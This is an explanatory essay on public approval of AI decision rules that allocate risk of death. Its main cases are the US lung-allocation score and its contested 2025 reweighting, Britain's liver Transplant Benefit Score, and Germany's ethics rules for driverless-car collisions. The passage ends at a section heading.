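# Prior public authorization of AI decision rules in matters of life and death

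## What prior public authorization means and how it can be judged

Prior public authorization is permission that a public body must give before anyone may use a rule, a product or a study that puts people at risk. Medicines regulators, aviation authorities and research ethics committees have worked this way for decades. Computer programs now raise the same question, because some of them settle who bears a risk of death or injury when nobody can protect everyone. (In American medicine the phrase also names an insurer's consent to pay for a treatment, which is a separate matter.)

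Two patients need the same donor lung. The first is very ill and will probably die within the year without a transplant. The second is more stable, but younger, and likely to live longer with the new lung. A surgeon choosing at the bedside would weigh these things somehow, perhaps without being able to explain how. A program that ranks the two patients, as one does for donor lungs in the United States, has to use numbers. Somebody therefore has to make a moral decision about how much urgency counts against expected years of life, and that decision is written into the code before the lung arrives.

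### The rule and its weights

A harm-allocation rule is a rule, written or learned from data, that divides the risk of death or injury among people when not all of them can escape it. Its general form is short:

choose the action *a* that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a)

The sum covers every person *i* whom the action could affect. Here, pᵢ(a) is the probability that person *i* is harmed if the program takes action *a*, hᵢ(a) is how severe the harm would be, and wᵢ is how much harm to that person counts relative to harm to the others.

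Some invented figures show how the weight can change who gets the lung. Suppose the first patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying within the year without the lung and a 20 per cent chance with it, while the second has a 30 per cent chance without it and a 5 per cent chance with it. If each death counts as 1 and the patients are weighted equally, giving the lung to the first patient leaves 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 expected deaths and giving it to the second leaves 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, so the first patient gets it. If a committee then decides that the young should come first and raises the second patient's weight to more than 1.6 times the first's, the second patient gets the lung, although no medical fact has changed.

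Probabilities and severities are matters of fact, at least in principle. Doctors can estimate them from records and engineers from crash tests, and later data can prove these estimates wrong, which is not true of weights. However, measuring severity involves a moral choice about the unit. Counting deaths treats the loss of two years of life and the loss of fifty as equal, while counting years of life favours the young before any weight is applied. An approving body (the committee, agency, minister or legislature whose consent the rule needs) can therefore review every weight and still miss this choice.

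A system that learned its behaviour from data may favour some people over others even if it contains no number that could be identified as a weight. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a test of four large language models on a triage dilemma in which saving five patients means that another, who would otherwise survive, dies. Claude, Anthropic's model, was very hesitant to intervene, while the other three readily sacrificed one patient for five. All four did agree on the runaway trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person instead of five, and they intervened more often than human participants did. These were general models answering puzzles, not hospital allocation software, but a hospital that built on one of them would acquire a moral position that its developer had never disclosed.

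### Approval before use and judgment afterwards

Courts mostly judge harmful choices after the event. If a driver swerves into a cyclist to avoid a child, a judge may consider what a reasonable person would have done in that second. A doctor may face an inquiry or a claim for damages. Nobody could have approved the driver's choice beforehand, because the driver had not yet made it.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that automation forces an institution to decide in advance every criterion it will consider. The institution makes this choice before anyone is in danger, so a public body has time to examine and refuse it.

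One choice also reaches much further than it used to. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. Previously, no individual had that influence outside the legislative and judicial process. Likewise, a bad weight in driving software operates in every car that carries it, unlike a single driver's misjudgment. If the software worked as its makers intended, a bereaved family has no malfunction to complain of. Their objection is to the rule itself, which should have been debated before the first death.

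Rules decided in advance can fail in cases nobody foresaw. Barocas and colleagues retell the case of an automated system for judging whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. On a form that asked about foot problems, an assessor recorded that an amputee had none. Any human reviewer with discretion would have seen that this was absurd. Prior approval therefore cannot replace the ability to challenge decisions afterwards. Lazar's account of legitimate power provides for both, with limits on what power may do, constraints on how its holders use it, and ways to contest the result. People also dispute whether the law should require prior approval at all, as much over delay and cost as over principle.

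### Rules, products and procedures

A public body may approve a written rule, a product that contains a rule, or a procedure for making rules. Its choice strongly affects how much of the decision rule it can see.

A written rule, such as a table of points or a statute on what a driverless car may consider in a collision, is the easiest to inspect, but its meaning can change when programmers translate it into code. They make mistakes, and where the policy is vague they fill the gaps with their own judgments, which in effect makes them the policymakers. A body that approves only the text has therefore not approved what the computer does. Lazar cites the Australian "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits based on an income-averaging rule that the government had no right to apply.

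When the body judges a product, it tests the product's behaviour and may never see the weights. Testing behaviour is often the only option for learned systems. Barocas and colleagues distinguish software that learns to imitate past human judgments from software that finds patterns predicting some outcome. A system that imitates past triage decisions carries over whatever moral habits the earlier doctors had. A system that predicts survival does not, but someone chose survival as the outcome to predict, and that choice deserves as much scrutiny as the accuracy of the forecast.

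Approving a procedure means deciding who will make the rules and how. A legislature might create a committee, specify who sits on it and which reasons it may use, and leave it to write and revise the weights. This arrangement adapts well to new evidence, but the legislature consents to weights that nobody has seen yet.

### Expertise and reliability

Any approving body can be judged by five questions: what it knows, who can sway its decisions, how it handles disagreement, how reliable it is, and whether it has the right to decide.

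Technical expertise covers only part of the formula. Surgeons and statisticians are the right people to check probabilities and severities, but their training gives them no special authority over weights. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise writers on automated decisions for treating expertise, accuracy or efficiency as if any of these conferred a right to decide. A panel of thoughtful laypeople can argue well about weights but may not notice that a survival estimate came from skewed records. In practice, the more likely failure is that experts set the weights as if these were just another technical parameter, and nobody else objects.

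A reliable body decides like cases alike, and its approvals predict what happens in use. Consistency alone is not enough. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, describe a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, which is perfectly consistent but has nothing to do with winning races. To test robustness, Lazar also asks whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the outcome, and whether another model, about equally accurate overall, would have chosen different people. If two patients need the same lung and two good models would choose differently, an engineer's arbitrary choice of model could decide who lives. A body can learn how well its approvals predict what happens in use only if it collects results after granting them.

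### Capture

An approving body is captured when its decisions bend towards the interests of those it regulates, or of another party with power over it. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in a 1971 article, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" doesn't appear in it.

Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they pay for campaigns and lobbyists, while millions of citizens each lose too little to make it worth finding out. On this account, firms most want to keep rivals out. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas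 and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The statistical support was weaker than the argument's fame suggests. When Stigler tried to explain which states licensed which occupations first, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he concedes that the results "are not robust".

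Later writers often treated an industry's gain from a regulation as enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. Their main cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it is evidence only that Olney expected capture to happen.

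The standard may be too strict. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss admit that capture has not been proved even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the nearest thing to a clear case. Their distinctions of degree and kind are more useful for judging a body that still exists. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it should but better than no regulation would. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. In corrosive capture, firms get rules loosened, whereas the firms Stigler described wanted rules tightened against newcomers. In cultural capture, regulators absorb the industry's assumptions until they can hardly imagine another approach. All of these could happen with AI. A large developer might welcome an approval process that small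 rivals cannot afford, press for gentler tests, or supply so many of the body's members that choosing weights comes to look like an engineering matter.

Carpenter and Moss's first test for capture is hard to apply to harm-allocation rules. If citizens disagree about whether the young should come first, there is no settled public interest against which to measure a rule's drift. An observer is more likely to detect capture in a rule's factual assumptions, such as when a body accepts a manufacturer's optimistic failure rates, than in the weights it gives to different people.

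### Fair process where people disagree

People will continue to disagree about how much priority to give the worst off and whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) writes that several countries with universal health care first appointed national commissions to state the principles of rationing, but the principles turned out too general and unclear to use. Daniels proposed agreeing on a fair process instead.

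Daniels and Sabin's 2008 update of *Accountability for reasonableness* gives four conditions for such accountability. Decision makers must publish the grounds for their decisions. Those grounds must be reasons that the people concerned can accept as relevant. Decisions must remain open to appeal and to revision when new evidence or arguments appear. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions. This can happen through voluntary or public regulation, according to *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital. The makeup of a committee also matters. Commenting on a study of committees that chose new medical technologies, Daniels noted that the single lay member of the cardiac committee had been less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

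The framework fits software imperfectly. Daniels did not require a body to state its principles ahead of time and expected good reasons to emerge as real cases came up, but a program needs its criteria from the start. The nearest equivalent is to treat each version of a rule as a single decision. The body publishes the weights with its reasons, hears appeals against both the rule and its application, and approves the next version separately.

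Critics doubt that a fair process is enough to justify a decision. *The ethical canary* (2024) reports the complaint that nobody has defined what makes a reason "relevant", so the moral dispute returns as a dispute over which reasons to admit. People also disagree about what a fair procedure requires. The hope that open procedures make hard decisions easier to accept is partly a prediction about behaviour. Because a framework can be widely admired long before anyone has checked it, *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (2015) set out a plan for auditing decisions by the groups that commissioned local health care in England.

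### The right to decide

Legitimacy has two senses, and arguments about AI often shift between them. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide for others, and in the sociological sense if the public accepts that it has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt, who call the second sense "descriptive", show that the two can differ widely. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron were all seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people grow reluctant to question an institution once it is part of daily life. A poll in favour of an approving body is therefore good evidence that the public accepts its right to decide, but only a rough guide to whether it has that right.

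Engel reports that political scientists trace legitimacy to three sources: input (power comes from the people through participation), output (the institution solves problems) and throughput (the quality of the procedure in between). Engel and colleagues tried to separate the first two in a laboratory experiment. Participants earned money at a tedious task and paid 30 per cent of it as a tax to organisations on a list. They were willing to pay for a say in which organisations received the money, and paid more for a larger say. But most also expected to find the other participants' choices acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly as a means to the result. The stakes are lower with donations than with transplants, but a public that demands a voice in transplant decisions may still judge the deciding body by its outcomes.

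Of these sources, input sets the strictest requirements for an approving body. As Engel summarizes it, German constitutional law requires an explicit statute for any interference with freedom or property, and officials whose appointment traces back to parliament. Private bodies may exercise public power only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. This restriction is directly relevant when an approving body delegates part of its checking to the applicant or a private firm.

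Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects when they cannot do the same to you, and argues that good results alone do not justify it. Those who hold power must also be authorised and keep within limits, and citizens cannot authorise, check or dismiss what they have no means of knowing about. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. Because none of them can prove their appointment, none has any real authority over a passer-by. Those who exercise power through computers must likewise be able to explain how their systems decide, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

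They owe that explanation to the people whom the system ranks, but primarily to the political community as a whole. This makes the duty easier to meet, because it can be enough to explain the system without explaining every decision. Where openness would help people game the rule, elected representatives can receive the explanation in private. An approving body could meet much of the duty once, before the first patient joins the list.

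Lazar grants the objection that patients prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, but only for ordinary medicine, where trials can verify results, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. In organ allocation, patients who need the same lung have competing interests. A trial could show that a lung score saves more lives, which tests the probabilities and severities it uses, but no trial can show that its weights are right.

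## The score that ranks patients for donor lungs in the United States

American hospitals have ranked patients for donor lungs by a published points formula since March 2023. A public body approved the formula's weights before it ranked any patients, and anyone can look them up. Few other rules for allocating harm have come so close to full prior authorization. In November 2025 the same body changed one weight by an emergency vote, against the advice of its own specialists, and asked for the public's views only after the change had taken effect.

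### The network and the agency above it

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress provided for in a 1984 statute, sets the rules for distributing organs from dead donors across the United States. Its members include the transplant hospitals and the organ procurement organisations, regional non-profits that speak to donor families, recover the organs and offer them to hospitals.

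Each organ has a committee that drafts its policy. The Lung Transplantation Committee has transplant doctors and members who represent patients, children and the procurement organisations. A board of directors then decides what becomes policy. Federal regulation gives about half the board's seats to transplant doctors and at least a quarter to patients, donors and their families. An older list of seats from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) also includes tissue-matching experts, transplant coordinators and health charities. UNOS is the private non-profit that ran the OPTN for decades under a federal contract.

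The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the federal health department, oversees this system. It awards the contracts, sends representatives to committee and board meetings, and can direct the OPTN to write a policy on a given subject. For years UNOS and the OPTN effectively shared a board. According to the law firm Hall Render, this ended in March 2024, when UNOS gave up its members' seats under pressure from Congress. HRSA hired another non-profit to support the board, and some members of Congress objected to that too. Eight board members who represented patients and donors resigned during the reorganisation, and the American Society of Transplantation took this as a sign that HRSA was not listening enough to the people the system serves.

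A federal regulation that transplant specialists call the "final rule" limits what the OPTN may decide. Policies must make the best use of organs, avoid wasting them, give patients fair access and keep placement efficient. Where a patient lives or joins a waiting list should matter as little as possible. These aims conflict, and the regulation has no formula for balancing them, so the OPTN chooses the weights.

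A change to the weights normally takes a year or more. The committee defines a problem and asks a separate contractor, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, or other analysts to simulate possible remedies. It then publishes a proposal, takes public comments, revises the text and sends it to the board. This means that specialists check the facts before the board votes, and patients can dispute the value judgments.

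### What the score counts

Until March 2023, patients at hospitals within a fixed radius of the donor generally had priority for the lungs, so a very sick patient just outside the radius could lose them to a healthier patient just inside it. The Composite Allocation Score replaced this boundary with points, an approach called continuous distribution. Distance still affects the score, but a patient who is far away can make up for it with points for other factors.

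Each attribute has a weight, which is the most points it can contribute, and the patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on that attribute. The score is the sum of the products:

score = Σₖ Wₖ × rₖ

where Wₖ is the weight of attribute *k* and rₖ is the patient's rating on it. The weights add up to 100. In OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the original weights and those that replaced them in 2026 are as follows.

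| Attribute | What it measures | Weight from 2023 | Weight from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Post-transplant survival | Expected survival over five years with one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology | How few donors suit the patient's blood group, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 of the original 25 points), or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
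| Placement efficiency | Distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

Some of the score's moral choices are easy to see. A child receives 20 points for age alone, four-fifths of what the sickest adult can receive for urgency. The points for biology compensate patients who would otherwise wait longer through no fault of their own. For example, a short patient needs small lungs, and a patient with blood group O can take lungs only from a group O donor.

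The formula counts only the first five years of survival after a transplant, so the decades that a young adult might gain beyond that do not raise the score. The previous score counted only the first year after the operation and weighted survival without a transplant twice as heavily as survival with one. Giving the two measures 25 points each therefore shifted priority away from the sickest patients and towards those likely to live longest with new lungs.

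To choose the weights, the committee first asked transplant professionals, patients and members of the public to compare the attributes in pairs, as the OPTN later did for kidneys. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then simulated how different mixtures of weights would affect deaths, travel and access. The committee could see, for example, how many more people would die on the waiting list if children got more priority. It set the priority by judgment, because the simulations could not determine what it should be, and the board approved the result.

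### Organs that skip the list

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer scores every suitable patient and produces a ranked list. The procurement organisation is supposed to offer the lungs to the first patient's hospital, then the second's, and so on. Offering them to a patient lower down without a reason that policy allows is called allocation out of sequence. The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) repeats the OPTN's working definition, which covers organs offered, accepted or transplanted in breach of the list.

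In 2024, procurement organisations skipped waiting patients for 19 per cent of all organ transplants from dead donors, about six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The overall rate had fallen to 15.2 per cent by June 2025. For lungs, the rate was about 15 per cent in 2024, so roughly one lung in seven went to someone other than the patient the approved rule had picked, even though the software was working correctly.

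Some reasons for skipping patients are innocent. A donor's family may set a deadline, or a hospital may accept the lungs and then turn them down in the operating room, leaving no time to start again. Other reasons are harder to defend, such as a habit of calling the hospital most likely to say yes. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that the practice tended to put medically complex lungs into less urgent patients. This fits either explanation, because some of those lungs might otherwise have gone unused, and some of the patients passed over might have wanted them.

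### HRSA's case for a change

In October 2025 HRSA presented preliminary analyses in which lung allocation out of sequence had risen along with the introduction of the new score. The timing alone would prove little, but compliance with the allocation sequence had also fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had greatly changed the distribution of lungs, and least in the West, where the distribution had changed little.

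The proposed mechanism was logistical. When distance stopped being a boundary, the patients at the top of a list were no longer concentrated in a few nearby hospitals. The median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 patients rose from about 8 to 15 (OPTN 2025, summary of the committee's 30 October meeting). A coordinator who has to deal with fifteen hospitals while a donor is dying might well start taking short cuts, and HRSA's representatives thought that some of this had become learned behaviour.

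Several facts did not fit the explanation well. The median time between the first and last electronic notification had fallen since 2023. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before a coordinator would have had to contact many hospitals. Lungs allocated out of sequence also tended to travel farther than other lungs, as an HRSA representative had told the committee on 14 October, according to OPTN (2025). If coordinators were skipping patients mainly to avoid long journeys, one would expect those lungs to travel shorter distances.

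The committee also heard that the first hospital has an hour to answer an offer and each later patient's hospital has thirty minutes, even when several of the patients are at the same hospital. Reaching the twentieth patient can take eleven hours, however close the hospitals are to one another. Changing the weight on distance would not shorten this, but sending offers to several hospitals at once might, and several members preferred that remedy.

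HRSA's representatives also argued that about nine in ten patients on the waiting list had been affected by organs going out of order, and that the OPTN owed patients an orderly system instead of an arbitrary one. They said lawsuits were draining money that should have been spent on patients. They added that a policy has to be usable in every part of the country, and that continuous distribution had been designed so that the OPTN could adjust it when problems appeared. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, because patients have little reason to accept a carefully balanced formula if the person on the telephone can ignore it.

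### The committee's advice

The dispute had begun with an effort to help patients with blood group O, whose chances of a transplant had improved less since 2023 than those of other groups. On 14 October the committee was preparing to tell the board its plan, which was to change the points for blood group and study the skipping separately. Two days later the board asked it to reconsider the points for distance as well, to simplify logistics and improve compliance.

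In the first simulations, analysts raised the weight on efficiency, shrank the other weights in proportion, and kept the existing rating scales for distance. This shortened journeys, but deaths on the waiting list would probably rise and patients with blood group O would fall further behind. The committee told the board that it opposed any change expected to raise deaths. It asked for closer monitoring of the procurement organisations that skipped most often, and for the board to speed up several efficiency measures it had already approved, some of which still needed clearance from the White House budget office. When the committee's chair, the surgeon Matthew Hartwig, reported on 7 November, board members urged caution and fairness across patient groups, according to OPTN (2025).

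Six days later the committee learned that the board wanted a policy proposal in time for its meeting on 20 November. One of the suggestions before the committee was a trial increase in the efficiency points followed by a review, which OPTN (2025) called a "short-term PDSA" (plan, do, study, act).

On 17 November the committee considered three new ways of converting distance into points. The second cut a patient's efficiency points to a quarter between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. With a weight of 15 per cent, it shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of transplant programmes represented among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. This option also hurt children least, though the shortest patients, many of them women, might be at a slightly greater disadvantage.

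The benefit was also modest. The simulated change would remove about two programmes from the top of a typical list, after the 2023 score had added about seven. Nobody had shown that coordinators who skipped patients when the list had sixteen programmes would stop when it had fourteen. The simulations could not test this, because the records used to train them did not distinguish lungs allocated in order from lungs allocated out of order.

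Skipping had been declining for two months with no change in the weights. A patient representative warned against exposing patients to unknown risks and asked for a monitoring period. Other members wanted three to six more months of data. All twelve members who voted chose to keep the efficiency weight unchanged for the time being (OPTN, 2025). The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second scale with a weight of 15 per cent, and three abstained.

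Each side has since cited only part of this record. Patient groups cite the unanimous vote and generally leave out the fallback. The board could say that it took the least harmful option its specialists had identified, but the specialists had identified it only because they expected to be overruled.

### The emergency vote

The board met by video on 20 November. Hartwig told it that skipping had declined across the country, most of all for lungs, and was approaching its level before the 2023 score. The committee was uncomfortable with any change but had named a fallback. The board voted 30 to 2 to raise the efficiency weight to 15 per cent as an emergency action.

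Board members discussed how urgent the matter was, whether the recent improvement would last once people no longer felt watched, and what the decision would mean for other organs (OPTN, 2025). The OPTN had paused work on points systems like the lung score for those organs, and some board members hoped to restart it. The worry that the improvement might not last is reasonable, because procurement organisations knew that HRSA was counting, and people often follow rules better when someone is looking. But a few more months of monitoring, which the committee had asked for, would have helped to settle that question.

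In its resolution, the board promised closer monitoring and a chance for the public to comment within six months of the change taking effect. The new weight would lapse after twelve months unless the board adopted, amended or replaced it. Patients therefore get a review only after the new weight has begun to affect who receives lungs.

The change took effect in May 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' charity, had expected it on 7 May, more than five months after the vote. The comment period lasted about six weeks, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). The board could have held a comment period of that length between the vote and the start date and still changed the weights in May, so the November emergency, whatever it was, does not explain why patients could comment only after the vote.

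### What five points can change

An invented example shows the effect of the weight alone by keeping each patient's efficiency rating fixed, although the real change also replaced the two old distance scales with one new scale.

Patient A has 36 points from everything except efficiency, and an efficiency rating of 0.3 because the donor is far away. Patient B has 29 points from everything else, and an efficiency rating of 0.9 because the donor is close. Under the old weights, A scores 36 + 10 × 0.3 = 39 and B scores 29 + 10 × 0.9 = 38, so A gets the lungs.

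The new weights leave 85 points for everything else instead of 90, so those other points are multiplied by 85/90. A now scores 36 × 85/90 + 15 × 0.3 = 38.5 and B scores 29 × 85/90 + 15 × 0.9 = 40.9, so the lungs go to B.

The change is larger than "10 to 15 per cent" suggests, because efficiency gained weight while everything else lost it. Previously, a patient with the best possible efficiency rating could make up a deficit of 10 points on the other attributes against a patient rated zero for efficiency. That patient can now make up 15 ÷ (85/90), or about 15.9, of the old points. Relative to the medical and fairness points, being near the donor now counts for 59 per cent more. In the example, A leads B by 7 of the old points on the other attributes. B's advantage in efficiency could previously offset a lead of up to 6 points and can now offset one of up to 9.5, so B now ranks ahead of A.

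The committee's meeting summaries give the simulated effects on deaths, travel and transplant rates, but not the number of patients who would change places in this way. Places near the top matter a great deal, because on about three-quarters of lists a hospital accepts the lungs for one of the first twenty-five patients.

### The objections

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, the main professional body in the field, submitted the fullest criticism. ISHLT (2026) argued that the problem had largely been resolved before the vote, since lung skipping had returned to its earlier level, and that it had always affected fewer donors than in kidney or liver transplantation. The society also argued that the board had not shown that the old weight caused the skipping or that the new one would reduce it. It objected that the OPTN had acted before completing further modelling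 that the committee wanted, and warned that patients with blood group O, unusual antibodies or hard-to-match body sizes might lose access.

The society pointed out that skipping rose for livers after February 2020 and for kidneys after March 2021, when those organs began to travel more widely under quite different rules. It concluded that wider sharing, rather than the points system itself, was responsible. This argument partly supports the other side. If wider sharing causes skipping, giving distance more weight is a plausible remedy because it narrows sharing. The stronger objection is that this remedy reverses part of what the 2023 score was for. The final rule requires geography to matter as little as possible, and the OPTN had built continuous distribution partly to comply with it.

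Patients objected to the process as much as to the projected effects. In a February 2026 letter on behalf of patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the OPTN had acted without clear public communication and asked it to explain the timing of the comment period and the use of the emergency procedure. By May, the charity was warning in *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that early modelling pointed to more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The first simulations, which used the old distance scales, did show this, but in later simulations of the committee's named fallback option, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. A registry representative had warned the committee, however, that deaths on the lung list are too few for a real increase to show up quickly, and that patients who wait longer may reach the operation in much worse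 condition, a harm that the count of deaths on the list would miss.

The comments were heavily against the change. The lung programme at Penn Transplant Institute strongly opposed it, as did many private individuals. Nearly 350 people had used the Lung Transplant Foundation's online form by the last days of the campaign. The form supplied most of the wording, so hundreds of comments repeat the same paragraphs and cannot count as separate assessments of the evidence, but they do show that the people most affected had not accepted the decision. OPTN (2026) recorded that a fault on the website hid new submissions after 22 May. Many commenters could not see one another's comments until HRSA had the fault corrected, which it did when a board member asked why nothing was appearing.

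At the same meeting in June, a board member asked for public figures on skipping, broken down by organ, which would help show whether the emergency action had worked. HRSA replied that the figures were still in development. The board had changed the weights and planned to learn from the results, but the public still lacked the figures needed to judge them.

The board had not taken up the comments by late summer. Its agendas for 16 July (OPTN, 2026) and 20 August (OPTN, 2026) contain no item on the lung score. A separate draft policy on how procurement organisations should make offers was before the board in August, and it is closer to what the committee had recommended all along. The new weights will expire in May 2027 unless the board acts.

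The record looks more like a board under pressure to do something taking the option that was ready than like capture. HRSA, a federal agency with power over the board, wanted a result, and the board approved it over the objections of its specialists. ISHLT suspected that HRSA's plans for other organs had influenced the vote. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a shift away from the public interest, and HRSA was pursuing an aim that most patients share, that organs go to the people at the top of the list. The specialists had their own interests too, since their hospitals compete for these lungs, although a vote to leave the weights alone did not obviously favour any particular hospital.

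### How well the 2023 score has worked

The committee compared the two years before the score with two years from September 2023, when the OPTN adjusted its points for blood group. Patients of every blood group received transplants at a higher rate and waited less time. Deaths on the waiting list fell by a statistically significant amount for groups B and O. Group O patients benefited less than others. More lungs from group O donors were going to patients of other groups, some of whom were not in especially urgent need.

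The 2026 review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reached a similar conclusion. Access appeared to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with difficult antibodies, but group O patients and those at cautious hospitals still did worse. The improvements came with longer journeys for donor lungs and more skipping of patients on the list.

None of these comparisons can separate the score's effects from those of other changes in transplant medicine over the same years. An HRSA representative said in November 2025 that nobody could credit the improvements to the score alone. HRSA's claim that the score caused the skipping has the same limitation, though the regional pattern gives it some support. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that the 2023 weights did no general harm, and weaker evidence that they saved lives.

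### A British score with a hidden age limit

Britain's scheme for allocating donor livers failed in a different way. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced a national scheme that ranks many adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus how long they would live without it. The calculation appears purely medical, with no moral weights.

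Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 60, would both survive at least five years with a new liver. Without one, the younger would live for two more years and the older for one. The score gives the younger patient 5 − 2 = 3 years and the older 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient comes first. The younger might have gained forty years from the transplant, but the formula doesn't count survival beyond five years. In 2024, six years after the scheme began, Narayanan and colleagues criticised this in an essay on whether the algorithm systematically excludes younger patients.

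Transplant doctors found another fault in the formula. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues reported implausible results for patients with liver cancer. The formula could rate them as less in need of a transplant than similar patients without cancer. A likely reason is that doctors in earlier years had put cancer patients on the list while their livers still worked fairly well, which made cancer look almost protective in the records.

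The cancer fault is a mistake about probabilities that better data can correct, whereas the age effect comes from the choice of what to count. The technical case for a short horizon is that forecasts over twenty years would have to rely on data from patients treated with much older medicine. But the short horizon put young patients at a disadvantage even though no one had assigned them a lower weight.

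## Germany's law on unavoidable collisions of driverless cars

In 2021 Germany became the first country with a comprehensive law for driverless cars on public roads. In one clause, parliament set a rule for how a car should allocate harm when it can no longer avoid a collision. American lung patients can look up the weight of every attribute in their score, but the German clause contains no weights, so every manufacturer has to choose its own.

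The law covers vehicles that engineers class as Level 4. These drive themselves within an approved area, with nobody at the wheel, and can stop themselves safely if something goes wrong. The collision rule began with an ethics commission, parliament passed it, and it now depends on the authority that grants permits.

### The Ethics Commission and its rules

The federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the fourteen-member commission. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the heads of the largest motorists' club and of the consumer federation, and senior executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission had most of the expertise it needed, but its rules would affect Daimler and Volkswagen, whose executives helped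 write them, and no member specifically represented pedestrians or cyclists.

One of the commission's five working groups, led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, dealt with unavoidable harm. German lawyers had discussed the problem for a century. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop in time and can only choose whom to hit. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon away from a full passenger train, knowing that it will kill three workers on a siding. Neither thought the person deserved punishment. But both were asking whether to blame one person for one act. A court can excuse a desperate official without approving a general rule of the kind the commission had to write.

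The commission published twenty rules in June 2017, three of which concern unavoidable collisions:

- Rule 7 puts human life above all other interests. A car must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to a person.
- Rule 8 holds that genuine choices between one life and another depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise them, or to program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.
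- Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims against one another is hard to reconcile with its provision that programming to reduce the number of injured people may be justifiable. Such a program has to count the people who would be injured, and choosing the smaller number looks very much like offsetting.

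### The dispute over offsetting lives

The commission's commentary printed two lines of reasoning side by side, and they lead to different programs.

One argument is that when engineers write the software, nobody yet knows who will be in the car's path, so a rule that minimises victims can lower the risk to every road user, including those who later die because of it. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which a state may impose even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. The argument holds only if the program lowers the risk to all road users equally.

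The opposing argument is that a car may not steer into one person to spare three, because nobody owes their life to a larger group. It draws on a 2006 ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. The commission accepted this argument but suggested that the number of people might matter if everyone concerned was already in danger. It admitted that its members had not reached agreement and recommended further study.

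Stating the disagreement openly was more useful to parliament than a vague compromise would have been. But a manufacturer cannot program both answers, so someone still had to choose between them.

### What parliament enacted and left out

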